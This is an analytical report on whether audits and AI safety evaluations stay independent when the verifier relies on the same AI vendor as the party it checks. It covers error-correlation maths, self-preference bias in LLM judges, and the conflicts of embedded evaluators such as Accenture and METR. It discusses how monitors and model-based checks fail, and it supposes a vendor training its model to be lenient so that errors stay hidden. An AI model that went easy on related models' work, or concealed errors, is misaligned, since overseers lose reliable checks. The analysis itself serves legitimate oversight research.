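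PwC (2026) is rolling out Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's tools for programming and office work, first to teams in the United States and eventually to its hundreds of thousands of staff worldwide. It plans to train and certify 30,000 American employees. It has also set up a business that helps companies run their finance departments with Claude, after testing the model on journal entries and explaining why results differed from budgets.

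PwC also helped Anthropic's finance office expand its operations, controls and international payroll. Anthropic recently became a listed company, and PwC would now have trouble auditing it because the firm might have to judge controls it helped build.

*Big Four consulting has 2 AI nightmares* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that KPMG is building Claude into Digital Gateway, its platform for clients' tax and advisory work, and giving all 276,000 of its people access. KPMG will also help private equity firms install Claude Code at the companies they own. KPMG executives said the deal was not exclusive and that alliances with Microsoft and Google would continue. PwC did not describe its deal as exclusive either, and its work with OpenAI suggests it remains free to use other vendors.

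EY is most likely to use OpenAI's models through its alliance with Microsoft, because Microsoft has close ties to OpenAI. But Microsoft has also offered Claude in some of its Copilot products since September 2025, so an EY team could be using the same model as a PwC team without EY having an alliance with Anthropic.

PwC, KPMG and Deloitte, which all have alliances with Anthropic, did 64 per cent of FTSE 350 audits in 2024 and earned 75 per cent of the fees. A company in the index that runs on Claude is therefore more likely than not to have an auditor with an Anthropic alliance. If its audit committee wanted a Big Four firm without one, it could choose only EY, which might be excluded by rotation rules or by its consulting work for the company. Ruling out every firm with an alliance would be unnecessarily strict for now, because a firm with several vendors can use a different one for a particular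 audit.

Ordinary conflict rules do not stop an auditor from using the same AI vendor as its client. Suppose PwC has installed Claude in a company's finance department to prepare journal entries. The self-review threat should prevent PwC from auditing the company, so the company hires KPMG. KPMG had no part in the installation, but its staff may use the same model to check the entries.

### Do auditors use these tools in audits?

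The announcements are more about consulting than audits. PwC listed its priorities as software engineering, deals and reorganising departments such as finance. KPMG's executives talked mainly about tax and private equity. Both firms are giving Claude to all their staff, including auditors, but this does not show that the auditors rely on it for audit evidence.

Much of the use may still be shallow. KPMG and the University of Texas at Austin studied 1.4 million exchanges between KPMG staff and AI. Rema Serafi, who runs KPMG's American tax practice, told Lichtenberg that people got "meaningful outcomes" from only 5 per cent of the exchanges. The study covered KPMG's professionals in general, so the rate among auditors may differ. Newer agents also do much more of the work by themselves.

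In June 2025 the FRC reviewed how Britain's six largest audit firms approve automated tools, some of which use AI. It found that the firms generally tracked how often staff used the tools but did not formally measure their effect on audit quality. A firm that does not measure this is unlikely to notice that a tool keeps missing the same kind of error. Outsiders also cannot tell from the number of licences how much an audit opinion depends on a particular vendor.

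### Three kinds of dependence

A verifier can depend on a vendor in three ways, and they do not carry the same risks.

| Dependence | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| For tools | A model searches 10,000 contracts for unusual terms, and an auditor reads the ones it selects | The auditor never sees a contract that the model missed |
| For judgement | A model decides whether the evidence supports the value of a loan | The model accepts a poor argument, and nobody questions it |
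| For income | The audit firm earns fees from installing the vendor's products | The firm is slow to report a fault that would hurt sales |

In DeAngelo's terms, relying on a vendor for tools or judgement mainly affects the chance of finding an error, while relying on it for income mainly affects the chance of reporting one. Relying on a vendor for tools is the easiest to manage because the auditor can, for instance, read a random sample of the contracts the model did not flag. Checking is harder when the model also makes the judgement, because someone has to redo the reasoning and may be inclined to agree with the model if they have already seen its answer. How much a shared vendor reduces the value of a check depends on how often the auditor and the organisation make the same mistakes.

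An auditor can easily go from using a model as a tool to relying on its judgement without noticing. The auditor may first ask the model to find relevant documents, then to summarise them, and then to say whether they raise any concerns. The auditor may still sign the audit opinion but have little independent basis for it.

An audit firm can depend on a vendor for income even if its auditors never use the vendor's software. Suppose an auditor finds that a client's revenue is wrong because the client's AI agent recorded sales twice. The auditor can report the misstatement without blaming anyone. But if the agent runs on a model that the firm's consultants have installed at 200 other companies, a full explanation could embarrass the firm and worry its customers, which tempts the auditor to call the fault a one-off. The conflict is more direct if the verifier is examining the vendor itself, as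 Accenture did when it evaluated Anthropic.

A firm with access to Claude, GPT and Gemini can check each client's work with a model the client does not use. But if it also sells or installs products from all three vendors, it has a commercial interest in nearly every model a client might use. PwC's two alliances cover vendors with 86 per cent of API spending. KPMG works with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Because Microsoft resells OpenAI's models, KPMG has some tie to vendors with 95 per cent of that spending.

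Operational separation in Britain should reduce auditors' financial conflicts of interest, because audit partners at the Big Four no longer share in consulting profits. It does much less to make their tools and judgement independent, since a firm's auditors and consultants can still use the same AI models. An audit-only firm would have no AI product sales to protect, but it would have to buy its models from the same few vendors as everyone else.

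## How much is a check worth when both sides use the same AI vendor?

Suppose an organisation and its verifier each get 10 per cent of items wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about only 1 per cent of items, and the verifier can catch most of the organisation's mistakes. If they always get the same items wrong, the verifier catches nothing. Two copies of one AI model are often closer to the second case. Models from different vendors also share many mistakes, and it is less clear how much the vendor matters once the models differ.

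### When both sides are wrong

Error correlation measures how far two checkers tend to be wrong on the same items. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. If each errs on a share $p$ of items and the correlation is $r$, the share on which both err is

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$$

The first term is the overlap that would happen by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. With $p$ at 10 per cent, the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09$r$.

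| Error correlation | Items on which both are wrong | Errors the verifier catches, per 100 the reporter makes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90 |
| 0.40 | 4.6% | 54 |
| 0.50 | 5.5% | 45 |
| 0.68 | 7.1% | 29 |
| 1 | 10% | 0 |

The last column is 90 × (1 − $r$), so at a correlation of 0.68 the check loses 68 per cent of its value. A verifier that reports 90 per cent of the errors it finds would expose 26 of every 100 errors, compared with 81 if its mistakes were unrelated to the reporter's.

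A less accurate checker can therefore be just as useful if its mistakes are different enough. Suppose the reporter still errs on 10 per cent of items. If a verifier errs on 5 per cent and its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the reporter's, both sides would be wrong on 3.8 per cent of items. If it errs on 15 per cent with a correlation of 0.2, both would be wrong on 3.6 per cent. The second verifier would also raise more false alarms that someone would have to investigate.

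The formula can overstate the damage when an item has many possible wrong answers. If the verifier recalculates a figure and gets a different wrong number, the disagreement still shows that something is wrong. The formula fits better when the verifier only decides whether to accept a statement, because then there is only one way to miss an error.

### What ten copies of one checker are worth

An organisation might hope to make up for correlated checkers by using more of them. If $N$ checkers all have the same error correlation with one another, they give about as much information as this number of unrelated ones:

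$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

Ten checkers with a correlation of 0.68 are worth 10 ÷ 7.12, or about 1.4, independent checkers. Adding more can never raise that number above 1 ÷ 0.68, or about 1.5. The formula comes from the variance of an average, so it is better suited to a panel that pools its opinions than to one where a single objection stops an item.

The figure of 0.68 comes from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), in which four small models chose between a true and a false answer to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. It is the average correlation between copies of the same model, which ranged from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. Between different models, all from different developers, the correlation averaged 0.40. Ten checkers with a correlation of 0.40 are worth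 about 2.2 unrelated ones.

Begin and colleagues also let between 5 and 40 copies of Llama bet against one another in a simulated prediction market. The market was right 66 to 70 per cent of the time, no better than the 70 per cent that one copy achieved alone, and adding copies did not help. Giving ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, cut the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy, so copies of a model can be made somewhat less alike than they are by default. But these were small models answering questions that people often get wrong, and they probably learned some of the same misconceptions from the same kinds of text.

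Whether it helps to run a model again depends on where its mistakes come from. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) separates errors due to gaps in the training data from errors due to chance variation between runs of the learning procedure. Its mathematical results concern algorithms trained several times on one dataset, but the same distinction can be illustrated with a checker that is run three times. If the checker has a fresh 10 per cent chance of error on every item in each run, all three runs will be wrong on only 0.1 per cent of items, but if it always gets the same 10 per cent of items wrong, the figure stays at 10 per cent. A model that has never seen a rare kind of lease may misread it on every run, and so may any other model trained on the same documents.

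### Is it the model or the vendor?

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) provides the most direct test of what sharing a vendor adds. AI agents did retail and financial tasks such as applying refund policies, checking transaction limits and screening names against a watchlist, and ordinary code scored the results. The first agent in each pair ran on Mistral Small, and the second ran on the same model, a smaller Mistral model or Google's Gemma. In the main experiment of 18,000 tasks, the first agent passed its work to the second. In a secondary experiment, neither agent saw the other's output.

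The table shows how often both agents failed, as a share of the tasks on which at least one did.

| Second agent | First agent hands over its work | Agents work separately |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 90% | 83% |
| Different model, same vendor | 74% | 62% |
| Different model, different vendor | 79% | 64% |

When both agents used the same model, they failed 39 and 37 per cent of the tasks in the main experiment. If their failures had been unrelated, both would have failed on about 15 per cent of the tasks, but both failed on 36 per cent. When one agent hands work to the other, the first agent's mistake can cause the second's, but that cannot explain the overlap when they work separately.

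Changing the model clearly helped, but changing the vendor as well did not reliably help further. The apparent advantage of staying with the same vendor in the last two rows is misleading, because the smaller Mistral model failed more often by itself, which lowers the shared percentage even if its failures are just as closely linked to the other agent's. On a measure less sensitive to differences in failure rates, the vendor made no significant difference in either experiment in the table, though a different vendor did slightly better in a third set-up.

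This evidence comes from one pair of vendors and a few small models, so it does not show that vendors never matter. The agents also failed far more often than today's leading models probably would on such tasks. When Bhardwaj and colleagues had a stronger model, Grok 4.5, work before Mistral Small, Grok failed only 33 of 1,901 tasks, but Mistral failed all 33 of those too. Mistral was building on Grok's work and had not been asked to check it, but the result is a reminder that rare failures can still go uncaught.

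*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a much larger comparison, does find a modest vendor effect. It compares the wrong answers of 71 models on HELM, a set of test results from Stanford, and of 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard. When two models were both wrong on a HELM question, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against the 33 per cent expected if they had picked at random. On Hugging Face, where questions have more options, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent by chance.

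After allowing for accuracy and some other features, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than two from different companies, by 2.2 percentage points on HELM and 6.6 on Hugging Face. When they had 20 models rate how well CVs matched jobs, the effect of a shared company was too small to distinguish from chance. So most of the agreement remained when the companies were different. These percentages can't go into the joint-error formula because they are not error correlations and leave out how often both models are wrong.

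The value of a check probably depends mainly on whether the verifier uses the same model as the reporter. Suppose each side errs on 10 per cent of items, sharing a vendor always means sharing a model, and the correlations for small models apply. A verifier that chose its vendor at random would match the reporter's 41 per cent of the time and catch about 44 of every 100 errors. One that always chose a different vendor would catch 54. If two models from one vendor differ about as much as models from two vendors, a verifier could get much of that improvement by using another model from the same vendor.

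### How different are the vendors' models?

Models from different vendors learn from much of the same public text, and developers test them on many of the same benchmarks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which discusses AI systems that write and test software, therefore treats vendor labels as weak evidence of independence. It cites Nogueira and co-authors, who found that combining models made software more reliable, but the gain was less than half of what it would have been if the models had failed independently. The gain also depended heavily on which models they combined.

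Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, also call vendor labels weak proxies for independence, a point they take from earlier research, including Kim and colleagues'. Their own experiment tested an alternative to labels. They collected about 190,000 answers to open-ended prompts from 38 models and used file compression to measure how alike the models' writing was. Two texts share many patterns if they take up much less space compressed together than compressed separately. They then removed the similarity that came only from using the same characters equally often.

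On all ten benchmarks, models whose writing shared fewer patterns also shared fewer wrong answers. After a correction for chance, the least similar pairs had about half as much shared failure as the most similar pairs. Comparing the meaning of the answers did not predict shared failure nearly as well. However, the link was weak for individual pairs, with a rank correlation of about −0.22 after allowing for ability and meaning. A verifier could compare writing patterns to narrow its choice of models, but would still need to check how they fail on its own kind of work.

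Two other studies measured correlation between vendors directly. One of them, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), found an average error correlation of 0.43 among models from six laboratories. Of the questions that at least one laboratory's model missed, 47 per cent were missed by at least four of the six. The test had only 41 questions, and the paper warns that the direction of the result is stable but its size is not.

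The second study produced a much higher figure, which is easy to misread. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro gives as typical for human forecasters. Spiro concludes that the three models behave like a single oracle with some noise.

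Spiro defines each error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Both models' errors therefore contain the same outcome, which raises the correlation between them even if the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose two forecasters independently choose random probabilities around 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and half the outcomes are yes. The correlation between their errors is 0.25 ÷ 0.29, or 0.86. The comparison with people is fair only if the earlier researchers defined errors in the same way.

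The direction of the models' mistakes is better evidence of a shared flaw. All three overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. A verifier that used Gemini to check a forecast made with GPT-4o would have started with much the same bias.

### Do better models fail more alike?

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, so the problem may not shrink by itself as models improve. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often than two average models did, roughly six times the effect of coming from the same company. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points, slightly less than coming from the same company did.

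In programming, however, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that stronger models had more distinctive failures. AI-written programs still failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would suggest, and different programs by the same strong model tended to fail together. The results may differ from Kim and colleagues' because their tests were multiple choice, with some wrong answers designed to be tempting, while a program can go wrong in many ways. Auditing involves both kinds of task, so better models could make shared errors more common in some checks and rarer in others.

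Better models make fewer errors, even if the errors that remain are more alike. If two models each err on 10 per cent of items and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, both are wrong on 4.6 per cent. If two better models each err on 2 per cent with a correlation of 0.7, both are wrong on 1.4 per cent. Fewer errors go undetected, although the second model catches a much smaller share of the first one's mistakes.

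### Judges that favour their own work

A verifier may also ask a model to judge the reporter's explanation without redoing the work. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested whether models judge their own answers fairly. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen each answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models ranked it.

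Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other AI judges did, but by very different amounts. GPT-5.6 Sol raised its own answers by 2.94 places, Claude Opus 5 by 0.97, and the smaller Qwen model by 0.32. The judges all ranked the same answers, so the result doesn't simply reflect good models recognising good work. But the doctors' review of the answers was incomplete, so the other judges may sometimes have been wrong.

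Telling the judge models who wrote each answer slightly reduced the effect, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same questions. This suggests they respond to familiar style or reasoning more than to a name. Removing the scoring criteria made little difference. When the models ranked whole conversations with simulated patients, the effect fell to 0.53–0.62 places.

A model's preference for its own answers may extend to those of its vendor's other models. Judges from one vendor ranked the answers from that vendor's two models 1.27 places higher than judges from elsewhere did. Half of those answers were the judge's own, and Ansari and colleagues say their design cannot separate a preference for the vendor from a model's preference for itself. But if judges favoured only their own answers, averaging in the other model's answers should have lowered the figure considerably.

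Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, avoided that problem by never asking a model to judge its own output. They used a larger and a smaller model from each of four older open-weight families and collected 9,312 judgments between pairs of answers. An answer received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in its own family than from the other judges.

Awuni and colleagues also show how easily researchers can mistake quality for favouritism. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 16 points more support than it gave other families' answers, while the Yi judge seemed to show no preference for Yi. But Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. When the team compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi each received 7.6 points more support from their own judge.

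Much of the preference seems to come from familiarity. Judge models could predict text from their own family more easily, and controlling for this reduced the family effect by 61 per cent. A verifier's model could therefore rate an accounting explanation from a related model as more convincing simply because it is the kind of explanation the verifier's model would write. Swapping the order of the answers also changed the winner in 55 per cent of cases, so a single judgment was unreliable whichever family the judge belonged to.

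Other researchers have found weaker effects or none:

- *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a ratio for each of twelve judges, on which 1 means no preference. All twelve leaned towards their own output, with GPT-5 highest at 1.66, but the margin of error clearly excluded 1 for only three.
- *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while Qwen was 2.8 points harsher on its own.
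- *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found no strong sign that leading models went easier on their own families.
- *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family preference among three model families after removing differences in question difficulty and answer quality.

The preference is therefore common but not universal, and its size depends on the judge and the task. A verifier usually has to accept or reject a statement, not rank eight answers, and a judge could rank its own answer first and still detect a false figure in it. For accept-or-reject decisions, a result from Kim and colleagues may be more worrying. They used one model's answers to mark those of other models. The judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake, so it gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company.

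### Are the models alike, or are the questions hard?

Much of the evidence that AI models share flaws could reflect some items being harder than others, just as two unrelated students will both fail the hardest questions in an exam and pass the easiest. Suppose models get 1 per cent of easy items wrong and 46 per cent of hard ones, and a fifth of items are hard. Each model then gets 10 per cent wrong overall. Even if two models' mistakes are unrelated within each group, both will be wrong on 4.2 per cent of all items. This gives an error correlation of 0.36, close to the 0.40 that Begin and colleagues found between different models.

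*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed Kim and colleagues' data with a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability. On HELM, much of the extra agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. The paper also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. A researcher must therefore decide how much agreement to expect before saying that models agree "too much".

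But the correction can also hide a real problem, because if every model has the same blind spot, the method will label the questions they all miss as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models on HELM, the models looked unrelated, and a correlation appeared as they added models from other companies. The choice of models and questions can therefore change the result as much as the choice of baseline.

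The HELM result is still inconclusive because the models there may be too similar to tell whether their agreement comes from shared flaws or difficult questions. On Hugging Face, where the models vary more, some excess agreement remained. The models grouped more closely by developer and family than by overall accuracy or strengths in particular subjects.

The comparisons that change only the model are also fairly reliable. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models on the same kind of question, a gap that difficulty alone can't explain. Bhardwaj and colleagues drew all their tasks from the same sources, and a pair of agents whose model stayed the same gave similar results throughout. The studies of judges by Ansari, Awuni and their colleagues compare verdicts on the same answers, so question difficulty cannot produce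 the preference. Overall agreement between vendors is much weaker evidence of a common defect.

An error that both sides miss does the same harm to someone relying on the check, whatever the cause, and the joint-error formula still counts it correctly. The cause matters when the verifier decides what to change. If both models share a quirk, a different model may catch the error. If the item is hard, another model of similar ability will probably miss it too, so the verifier needs a better model or better evidence, such as a confirmation from the bank.

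### Outages, updates and the vendor's interests

Researchers have measured shared mistakes, at least on test questions and simple tasks. A shared vendor could also weaken a check through outages, updates and its own interests, but these risks are mostly inferred from how the arrangement works.

An outage is easier to notice than a shared mistake, and it usually delays a check instead of producing a false assurance. Sharing a vendor can even help a little, because an outage then stops both sides, whereas with separate vendors the reporter's agents may keep working unchecked while the verifier's vendor is down. The danger is greatest when the outage itself does damage. If a company's agents stop halfway through a batch of payments, a verifier that depends on the same service cannot help establish which payments went through. Choosing a different vendor may not prevent this if both vendors run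 their models in the same cloud.

Errors introduced by a model update are harder to detect when both sides receive the update at the same time. Suppose a new version starts to record a type of customer deposit as revenue. The verifier will see a discrepancy if only the reporter has the new version, but if both have it, their figures will still match, and the extra revenue may look like the result of a good quarter. The verifier could run both versions on the same records and compare the results, if the vendor keeps the old one available.

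An update can also make an earlier measurement of correlation out of date. Begin and colleagues compared versions of a model before and after training on examples of preferred answers, a common step in making chatbots. In a 70-billion-parameter version, accuracy rose from 68 to 78 per cent, but the error correlation between copies also rose, from 0.47 to 0.75. A customer would see the improvement but might not realise that copies of the model had become less useful as checks on one another. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* therefore recommends measuring independence again after every update. These findings do not show how often ordinary updates introduce the same accounting error on both sides.

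The vendor's interests could matter even if its models make few mistakes. A company that sells bookkeeping agents would rather customers didn't hear that the agents get revenue wrong, and it also controls the model a verifier may use to check for such errors. But it would lose business if its model became known for approving false accounts. The studies of self-preference do not show that any vendor has acted on an interest in hiding errors, and the small drop in preference when judges saw the models' names is mild evidence against deliberate favouritism. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether a vendor had trained its model to be lenient or the model had missed an error by accident, because either could lead the verifier to approve the same false figure.

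## How independent are the firms that evaluate AI developers?

One way to check whether a vendor has trained its model to be lenient is to send an outsider into the company to look, which AI developers have begun to allow. Outside evaluators test whether a model could help an attacker or might act against its developer's wishes, and some now also examine how the developer trains and supervises it. Few organisations can do this work. The largest also sells the developers' products, and the best-known non-profit is small and depends on the developers for access.

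In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. These "embedded" evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to the idea. He compared it to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff and the bank cannot dismiss them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke an evaluator's authority whenever it likes.

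### Accenture's two roles at Anthropic

On 18 September Anthropic announced that the consultancy Accenture would evaluate its models from inside the company. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Its evaluators will attack models to find weaknesses, assess whether the models behave as intended and test their safeguards. Unlike an outsider who receives only the finished model, an embedded evaluator can also observe training, follow decisions about the model's release and question employees. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations.

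*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluator's work directly. When it announced this, Anthropic said that pooled or government money would be better, but that neither source exists yet.

Accenture also makes money from Claude. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic formed a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). They agreed to develop products together for banks, health companies and governments, and to share the cost of a centre that would design more of them. Tens of thousands of Accenture's programmers were to get Claude Code, in what Amodei called "our largest ever deployment". Stanciuc notes that Accenture was still the largest user of Claude Code when it became an evaluator.

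Accenture may have more money at stake in its sales of Claude than in the evaluation work. Suppose the 30,000 trained staff spend a tenth of their time on Claude projects, and Accenture charges clients $150,000 for a year of one person's work. Those projects would bring in $450 million a year, while Anthropic's $1 billion would bring Accenture at most $200 million a year. The staffing and price assumptions are invented, but a report that Claude is unsafe could clearly deter the banks Accenture is selling it to.

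American rules would make it hard for a financial auditor to have a relationship like this. The SEC generally bars an audit firm from direct business relationships with a client, except when the firm provides professional services or buys the client's products as an ordinary customer. Joint products and a jointly funded design centre seem to fall outside both exceptions. But the rule covers audits of accounts, not evaluations of AI models, so Accenture does not break it by doing both jobs.

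On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and evaluators published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It asks AI companies not to use evaluators that they own or govern, that have "other significant commercial business" with them, or whose payment depends on the findings. Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business. The letter is not binding. Some signatories work at METR, SecureBio and Transluce, smaller evaluators that could gain if developers stopped hiring big consultancies. However, they signed in a personal capacity, and the condition follows the same reasoning as the rules for auditors, so their interest is not a good reason to dismiss it.

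Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) instead says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could pass this test while failing the letter's, because a very large firm can do a lot of business with a company without depending on it. Accenture had also announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the Anthropic deal, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). That partnership makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but it would create much the same conflict if Accenture evaluated OpenAI.

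There is still a reasonable case for using Accenture. If an evaluator costs $500,000 a year, including computing, $200 million would pay for 400 evaluators for a year. Accenture knows how large companies use AI, so it may notice failures that a laboratory test would miss. It also has many other clients who would trust it less if it approved an unsafe model, which is DeAngelo's argument for large auditors. Without a pooled fund, Anthropic's practical alternative, at least for now, was to rely on smaller organisations.

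### A non-profit with fewer people

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, avoids some of these conflicts. It is funded by donations, and it states on its donation page that it cannot accept gifts from employees of leading AI companies or gifts made at their direction. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments.

In October 2026 Anthropic said it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. METR took no payment for the assessment it published on 5 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing, headcount and the use of AI. They were assessing a company that investors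 valued later in November at about $1.75 trillion.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. This public disagreement is good evidence that METR does not simply repeat a developer's view. It is weaker evidence of what METR would do if it found something that could stop a profitable release, because it agreed with Anthropic on the main question.

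METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has acknowledged that the organisation can face conflicting incentives. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Barnes wrote that METR accepts donations from individual employees of AI companies, with limits such as excluding senior decision-makers and keeping these gifts below half of its funding. METR's donation page is stricter, so it seems to have tightened its policy. Barnes also wrote that several companies let METR use their models for free for general research, even when it is not evaluating them. Although METR receives no fee, a harsh report could put this free access at risk.

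Free models can also bring back the problem of a shared vendor. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic supplied free tokens for the 2026 assessment, and that METR used them mostly to analyse data. So METR probably used Claude to examine evidence about Claude. Anthropic could hardly have let METR send confidential data to a competitor's model, but an open-weight model on a machine inside Anthropic might have provided a second check. Data analysis is fairly easy to check by other means, such as statistical software, so the overlap matters less than if Claude had judged whether Anthropic was safe.

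Some critics object more to METR's social ties than to its funding. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that rules like those for accountants would probably disqualify METR. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that counts AI risk among its priorities. A shared worry about AI could make an evaluator harsher rather than more lenient, but either bias would be a problem for a reader who wants a neutral opinion.

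The table compares the two evaluators on the five threats that the IESBA code lists for accountants.

| Threat | Accenture | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Earns money from evaluations and from work with Claude | Takes no fee, but benefits from free models and access |
| Self-review | May have to judge safeguards in products it helped design | May hesitate to contradict its own earlier reviews |
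| Advocacy | Promotes Claude to its clients | Has no product of Anthropic's to sell |
| Familiarity | Works with Anthropic in a joint business group | Some staff have friends at AI companies |
| Intimidation | Could lose the evaluation and the partnership | Could lose access |

METR has the weaker financial ties, but Anthropic could exclude either evaluator. Using both should still help. If each had a 50 per cent chance of exposing a particular problem, and their failures were unrelated, at least one would expose it 75 per cent of the time. With an error correlation of 0.4, the figure would fall to 65 per cent. One reason to expect some correlation is that both depend on Anthropic for access, so they might avoid the same sensitive subject.

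Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and has held early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, that evaluator would belong to a company that profits when AI developers expand.

### Who controls what evaluators publish

Evaluators also need to be able to tell people about the problems they find. In September 2026 Amodei said they should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. But in private talks, both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over publication, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that reports could reveal trade secrets and that embedded evaluators might take those secrets to competitors.

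*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods, reach their own findings and decide what to publish. New firms have less freedom because Anthropic checks and must approve their reports until the firms are familiar with its models. OpenAI denied seeking a veto over entire reports. It said it usually cuts confidential details and lets evaluators disclose any large cuts.

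Anthropic's exception for new firms could be important because embedded evaluation has only just begun, so most firms that do it will be new to it. New evaluators also have the least power to refuse such terms. The exception would matter less if Anthropic set an end date for its right of approval.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much even an established evaluator may have to leave out. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were meant to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say whether important findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could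 and could not discuss.

Someone familiar with past dealings between evaluators and AI companies told Reuters that trade secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. Suppose a developer finds a way to make its AI do research twice as fast. The method would be valuable to competitors and would also be the best evidence that the developer's models are improving dangerously fast. An evaluator might be able to publish its conclusion but not the evidence for it.

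Readers of a financial audit don't see most of the auditor's evidence either, but accounting has detailed standards, and regulators such as the PCAOB and the FRC can inspect an auditor's files. AI evaluators have no settled standards or established inspector, so their readers have less reason to trust a conclusion without seeing the evidence. Under the open letter's proposal, developers would cut material only for reasons such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and would set a time limit on the process. Disputes could still arise, most likely because companies cut too much on grounds of intellectual property.

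The letter also asks that evaluators be able to speak directly to a company's board. This could make a real difference at Anthropic. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, describes a trust that generally has the power to elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trustees are supposed to be independent and have no financial interest in the company. If the directors they elect chose the evaluators and read their uncut reports, the board would act much like an audit committee. The public would still have to rely on the directors' account of the reports.

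### Protecting secrets can make evaluators scarcer

Developers and evaluators have also discussed having company employees watch embedded teams work. That could discourage leaks, but it could also discourage employees from speaking frankly to evaluators. The open letter therefore asks for private conversations with staff.

Another idea is to bar evaluators embedded at one AI company from working at another at the same time. If three developers each wanted two evaluation organisations, they would then need six in total, rather than two that each served all three. METR, which has worked with five developers, would have to choose among them and would find it harder to compare companies' safety practices.

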